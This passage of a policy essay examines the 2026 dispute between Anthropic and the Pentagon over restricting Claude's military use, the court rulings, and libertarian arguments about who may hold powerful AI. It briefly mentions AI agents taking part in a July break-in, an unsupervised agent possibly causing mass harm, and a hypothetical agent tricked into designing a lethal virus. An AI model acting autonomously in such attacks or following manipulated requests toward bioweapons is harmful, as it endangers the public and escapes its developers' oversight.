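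Future agents could do more damage than these did. OpenAI calls the July break-in a "warning shot", and one of the investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, thinks it "might be the last one we get". GPT-6.2 Astra can get through AISI's Zero Energy network, which GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the break-in, could not. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI had released Astra to the public about two weeks before AISI announced the result. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested an earlier version and that the public one has stricter safeguards.

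The same report describes a large AI-assisted attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late November. On the fifth day, millions of benefit claimants still could not use many of its online services. By 1 December the government had not said who was responsible, and there is no evidence that an agent acted on its own. But if an unsupervised agent did something similar, a court would have to compensate millions of people for small losses that are hard to prove. Many would get nothing, and a payment two years later would not much help someone who could not buy food that week.

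A containment rule would add little to the costs of a developer like OpenAI, which already monitors its agents and could pay for most of the harm they do. It would make more difference to a small company that runs equally capable agents but has too few assets to survive a serious lawsuit.

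## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over who may hold powerful AI

In early 2026 the American government wanted to be free to use Anthropic's model, Claude, in two ways that the company did not allow. When Anthropic refused, the government barred it from military contracts. This differs from requiring containment or forbidding a company to publish a model's weights, which restrict the company to protect other people. Some commentators defended the government by comparing AI to nuclear weapons, which no government would leave in private hands. Libertarians had mostly argued about whether anyone may own such a weapon, but these commentators assumed that someone would and argued that it should be the state.

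### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin recounts how the relationship broke down. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, discussed putting Claude on a new platform. It told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them, but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and kills people without a human decision.

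Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given how grave a mistake might be. Anthropic also believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not considered when they wrote the existing rules. Anthropic's bans on these two uses were only terms in a contract. It had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the military did with the model.

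On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop its restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a company's products out of military contracts. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is too important to do without.

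Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth also forbade defence contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic pointed out in court that the department still required it to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

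### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In March, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in the California case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her remark that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude".

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The government had argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after the military installed it, but it abandoned the argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was distrust of a company that criticised it in the press. Lin held that punishing Anthropic for its criticism violated the First Amendment, though she added that the department could buy AI from anyone it liked.

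A month later, on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld Anthropic's exclusion under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers interference by "any person", while the law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The majority therefore did not require Anthropic to have meant any harm. It also disagreed with Lin about the motive, finding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements.

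According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges relied on Claude's refusal to help researchers at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms. The department feared that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during a battle. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court thought Anthropic could influence Claude because the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 act also required malicious intent.

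The evidence of unreliability is weak. The agency was apparently the CDC, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. But that is equally true of the models other companies sell to the department.

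In October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. By early December the court had not announced a decision, and the two sides had not settled. The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own contracts, while Lin's injunction still blocks the wider measures.

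A libertarian can accept most of that result. A customer may tell his suppliers what to put in the goods he pays for, and Anthropic had no right to the military's business. Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic is harder to defend. Libertarians usually let a private firm refuse to deal with anyone who trades with a company it dislikes, but the government pays for its boycott with taxes and allows no rival army that contractors could sell to instead. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, took Anthropic's side in the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

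### If AI is like a nuclear bomb

Amodei had himself compared AI to nuclear weapons. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economics writer Noah Smith quotes Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery and asked what would follow if everyone took the comparison literally. Thompson argues that an elected president and Congress should decide how America uses its military power, and that nobody elected Amodei. But he thinks that, democracy aside, any American government would have had a strong incentive to destroy a private company that had built nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military.

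Thompson concedes that today's models do not rival the armed forces. But he thinks that if AI is on course to rival them, as Amodei says, the government cannot tolerate such an independent power. In that case, he argues, Anthropic must let the government decide how to use its models, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

Smith agrees, although he is a friend of Amodei and dislikes Hegseth's methods. He argues that a state must have a monopoly on force, because if a private militia can defeat the army, the state can no longer make laws or protect anyone. He thinks this is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working main guns. He argues that if Anthropic alone controlled a superhuman AI that obeyed orders, Amodei would be the "Emperor of Earth", and that if several companies each had one, their chief executives would be warlords.

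Smith is wrong about the tank. Federal law lets a civilian own one with a working gun if he registers the gun and pays a tax, though some states forbid it. A man with a tank could overpower a village police station, but he could not defeat the army, and American law evidently does not treat him as a rival government. Smith's principle therefore applies only to a weapon powerful enough to overcome the state, and by Thompson's own account Claude is not that powerful.

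Much of this argument is also a prediction about what governments will do. A government may well seize anything that threatens its power, but a gang would do the same to a rival gang, and nobody thinks this gives the gang a right to do it. Rothbard thought states and gangs differed mainly in size. To persuade a libertarian, Thompson and Smith have to show that the government would be entitled to take the technology, for example because it would keep the technology more safely or because it answers to voters.

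The comparison with nuclear weapons does not fit what the Pentagon did either. If no company may hold such a weapon, it doesn't matter whether a company cooperates. Yet the administration dropped Anthropic and turned to OpenAI, another private company that keeps the weights of its strongest models. Someone who believed in state custody would have wanted both companies' weights. Using the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened to do, would have come closer to state custody, but as he described it, Anthropic would only have had to supply Claude without restrictions.

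Smith also worries about what members of the public could do with AI agents. He imagines Eric, an angry teenager who tricks a Claude agent into designing a lethal virus and getting a laboratory to make it and mail him a sample. Smith asks why people need no licence for agents that may soon be more dangerous than any gun. He compares agents to cars, which people may own despite the danger because the economy depends on them. The danger from people like Eric is a reason to limit what customers can do with a model, as OpenAI does with Astra, but not to give the model to the army, since a government that took over Anthropic would still have to decide what Eric may ask Claude to do.

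### The company that would not sell its bomb

a16z's *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* turns the same argument into a story. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, has a financial interest in the dispute. It has invested in competitors of Anthropic, including OpenAI, and in military suppliers such as the weapons maker Anduril.

In the essay's thought experiment, it is 1945 and President Truman is about to order an invasion of Japan that may cause millions of casualties. He gets a call from Robert Oppenheimer, who runs the McBombalds Corporation, which sells fast food and weapons and has just tested an atomic bomb. Truman wants to buy two bombs. Oppenheimer refuses to let him drop them on cities, but offers to demonstrate one in an uninhabited place. Any bomb he ships will contain a switch that disarms it near a population centre. McBombalds can turn the switch off, and will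 keep bombs of its own.

The essay acknowledges that Truman's choice is not obvious. But it argues that once someone can build such a weapon, the only question left is whom to trust with it, and critics of the government must explain why somebody else deserves that power more. It also argues that fighting a war to keep nuclear weapons from Iran while treating the next superweapon as ordinary private property is confused.

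The story is unfair to Anthropic in one respect. Oppenheimer's switch works no matter what Truman does, but Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the military had installed it. A closer comparison would be a bomb that came with a signed promise not to use it on cities.

The story also suits a libertarian audience poorly. Rothbard would have said that Oppenheimer was right to forbid the bombing of cities but wrong to keep his own arsenal, and that Truman was wrong to want the bombs for use on cities. The essay rules out this answer by assuming that someone must hold the weapon. It also places the burden of proof on the government's critics, while libertarians place it on whoever proposes to use force.

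The essay does have a good point against Anthropic. The company has warned for years that AI could become as dangerous as nuclear weapons, so it can hardly expect the government to treat its product as ordinary software. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that a Trump-aligned think tank has cited Anthropic's statements about the threat from frontier AI in urging the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case.

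### Forbidding uses instead of taking the technology

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel accepts part of the government's case, saying that as Secretary of War he would probably have refused Anthropic's terms too. He imagines Elon Musk selling the military access to his Starlink satellites while reserving the right to cut it off during a war he considers unjust. No army could rely on such a supplier. But Patel objects that the Pentagon threatened to destroy Anthropic when it could have just stopped buying from the company.

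Patel thinks AI is more like industrialisation than a bomb because it will change how people make almost everything, so a government that controlled it would control a large part of ordinary life. He wants the law to forbid particular destructive uses, such as attacking computers or making biological weapons, and leave the technology in private hands. He also thinks Anthropic was naive to campaign for regulation, because a power-hungry leader could stretch vague terms such as "catastrophic risk" to cover anything the leader wanted to control.

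The D.C. Circuit's ruling supports this last fear. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that people had associated the 2018 act with hostile or compromised suppliers. Officials may now be able to use the act against any American company whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs.

Patel's proposal resembles Rothbard's rule and shares some of its weaknesses. A ban on using AI to make plague does little good if the police learn of the offence only when people fall ill. A ban on destructive uses also does not clearly cover a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where no person chose the harmful use.

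Dean Ball, whose plan for private certifiers would protect developers from some lawsuits, gives the state a larger role in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*. He wants it to manage the risk that someone will misuse a model to cause a catastrophe, though he opposes nearly all AI regulation and does not expect AI to kill everyone. He calls himself a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy.

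Ball gives four reasons. Catastrophes are very bad, and national defence is one of the main purposes of a state. Companies also have too little incentive to prevent disasters that would cost more than the companies themselves are worth, such as a $5 trillion cyberattack carried out with a model from Anthropic, which was worth $800 billion when he wrote. Finally, security agencies will intervene anyway once they realise what the models can do.

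Anyone who accepts a minimal state should give weight to the appeal to national defence, because such a state exists to protect people from attack. The argument about incentives is also sound. Ball thinks the last reason may be the most important. Like Thompson, he predicts how governments will behave, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He expects the state to get involved, so he wants people who distrust it to define a narrow role for it beforehand, with private institutions between the agencies and the developers. He thinks libertarians who deny the risks will only briefly delay the government's attempt to monopolise advanced AI, which he calls "the ultimate dystopia to avoid".

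Ball and Patel both joined a brief supporting Anthropic. They disagree mainly about whether a narrow role would stay narrow. The history of the 2018 act gives Patel reason to doubt that it would, but his plan includes nothing to stop a security agency from ignoring the limits and taking control in an emergency. Ball at least tries to give the agencies enough influence that they will not want to take over.

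### Whether a state may hold what it forbids

A ban on private nuclear weapons does not imply that a government may keep them. Rothbard demanded nuclear disarmament because a government, like a private owner, cannot aim these weapons at aggressors without also killing innocent people. Claude, like Kimi K3, can be used against aggressors alone, so Rothbard's argument gives no reason to take Claude from Anthropic or to keep it from the army.

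The test does apply to what the army wants to do with Claude. A weapon that chooses its own targets passes only if it can tell aggressors from bystanders, and Amodei refused to allow Claude's use in autonomous warfare because he thought it was not yet reliable enough. The Blocks tolerate guided missiles that sometimes miss, so they would have to ask how often Claude picks the wrong target. The answer would be the same whether a general or a private citizen gave the order.

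Nozick held that a protection agency or a state has only the rights that people transfer to it. People cannot transfer rights they don't have, so if no citizen may keep a nuclear bomb, citizens cannot have given the government the right to keep one. Smith's monopoly on force does not solve this problem, because in Nozick's theory the dominant firm has no special right to its position. Anyone may stop others from using methods that are too risky, but only the dominant firm is strong enough to do so throughout the territory.

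A defender of the state can reply that the ban depends on risk. Perhaps nobody may keep a bomb without guards and procedures good enough to protect the neighbours, and only a government can provide them. The government then needs no special right to keep a bomb, because it meets a condition that private owners don't. But if a company provided equally good protection, the government would have to let it keep a bomb too. American law takes roughly this approach to nuclear fuel, which companies may own if they guard it and admit inspectors. For Claude, the argument depends on whether the Pentagon would guard and use the weights more safely than Anthropic does. Neither Smith nor the a16z essay gives evidence that it would.

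Having fewer holders also reduces the danger, other things being equal. Suppose five companies each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.5 per cent.

Putting a single government in charge of powerful AI makes people safer only if the government is less likely than private companies to cause a catastrophe of a given size. Nobody knows either probability. A government may have better guards than a company, but it also has enemies to fight and can keep its mistakes secret.

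### Defence, reliability and voters

The need to deter other states might still justify state custody. Citizens have a right to defend themselves, and they can transfer it to a government that does the job better. This argument is stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear deterrent works by threatening to kill foreign civilians who have attacked nobody, whereas an AI that finds intruders in a computer network need not hurt anyone innocent. But for defence the government needs only access to good models, which it can have while companies have them too, and Hegseth told Amodei that the department had "many other vendors".

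The need for reliable equipment has similar limits. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a crucial supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. A commander does need to know before a battle what his equipment will do. But the department can choose another supplier, negotiate firmer terms or train its own model. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the department was close to moving its classified work elsewhere. If the department could replace Claude within months, it didn't need to take Claude from Anthropic.

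Thompson's appeal to voters is the most serious argument for state custody, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Libertarians deny that a vote creates a right to do what would otherwise be wrong. Nozick imagines a slave whose master hands control of him to the master's 10,000 other slaves. They decide everything by vote and eventually count his vote too. Nozick asks when the man stopped being a slave. Patel similarly denies that anyone has a duty to help an elected leader violate other citizens' rights.

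Elections could make the government a safer holder of powerful AI, even if they give it no extra rights. But voters had decided little in this dispute. "All lawful uses" includes anything Congress has not forbidden, and Anthropic complained that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. If Congress debated and approved mass surveillance by AI, Thompson could say that an unelected executive was obstructing the public's decision, but no such vote supported Hegseth's demand.

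### Obedient machines in government hands

Patel thinks the law already allows some forms of mass surveillance. Without a warrant, the government can buy much of the data that people give to banks, email providers and telephone companies, though since 2018 the Supreme Court has required a warrant for some phone location records. No agency has enough people to read all this data, which Patel thinks is the main obstacle to mass surveillance.

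AI could do the reading. Patel takes the 100 million security cameras in the United States and supposes that a model examines one picture from each every ten seconds, or about 3.15 million pictures per camera a year. Each picture uses 1,000 tokens, the small units in which models process text and images, and a million tokens cost 10 cents. The annual cost is

100 million × 3.15 million × 1,000 × $0.10 ÷ 1 million ≈ $31.5 billion.

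Patel rounds this to $30 billion and expects the price of a given level of ability to fall tenfold each year, which would bring the cost to $300 million two years later. He leaves out the cost of collecting pictures from the cameras' many owners. But if prices fall as he expects, a true cost ten times his estimate would delay the programme by only a year.

Governments have also depended on people who could refuse orders. In 1989 East German border guards let crowds through the Berlin Wall instead of shooting them. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, saw a warning of five American missiles, judged it false and did not report an attack. An AI that always obeyed would have fired on the crowd and reported an attack. Patel therefore wants models to have their own robust moral sense, although he recognises that people will disagree about which orders a model should refuse.

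The same obedience would be dangerous in a company, but a government can already tax and imprison people, which a company ordinarily cannot do. Smith can answer that this difference disappears once a company's AI can defeat the army, and that a libertarian would then have no reason to prefer the company. But his remedy would give the same AI to an organisation that already has police and prisons. He relies on voters to control the government, yet a government that no longer needs soldiers and clerks to cooperate has less reason to respect an election.

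Private custody is a weak safeguard by itself. Patel expects that within about a year of a company's refusal, the government could use an open-weight model of similar ability, which no company could withhold. He therefore wants laws against authoritarian uses of AI. Such laws would have to bind the government as well as private citizens, and they would be hard to enforce against officials who work in secret. The National Security Agency, for example, collected Americans' phone records for years under a secret court order, until Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013.

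Anthropic could not have exposed such a programme by monitoring Claude, because it could not see how the military used the model. But because the company refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use, the demand came before two courts and newspapers reported it. If the Pentagon had owned the model, no outside company could have refused.
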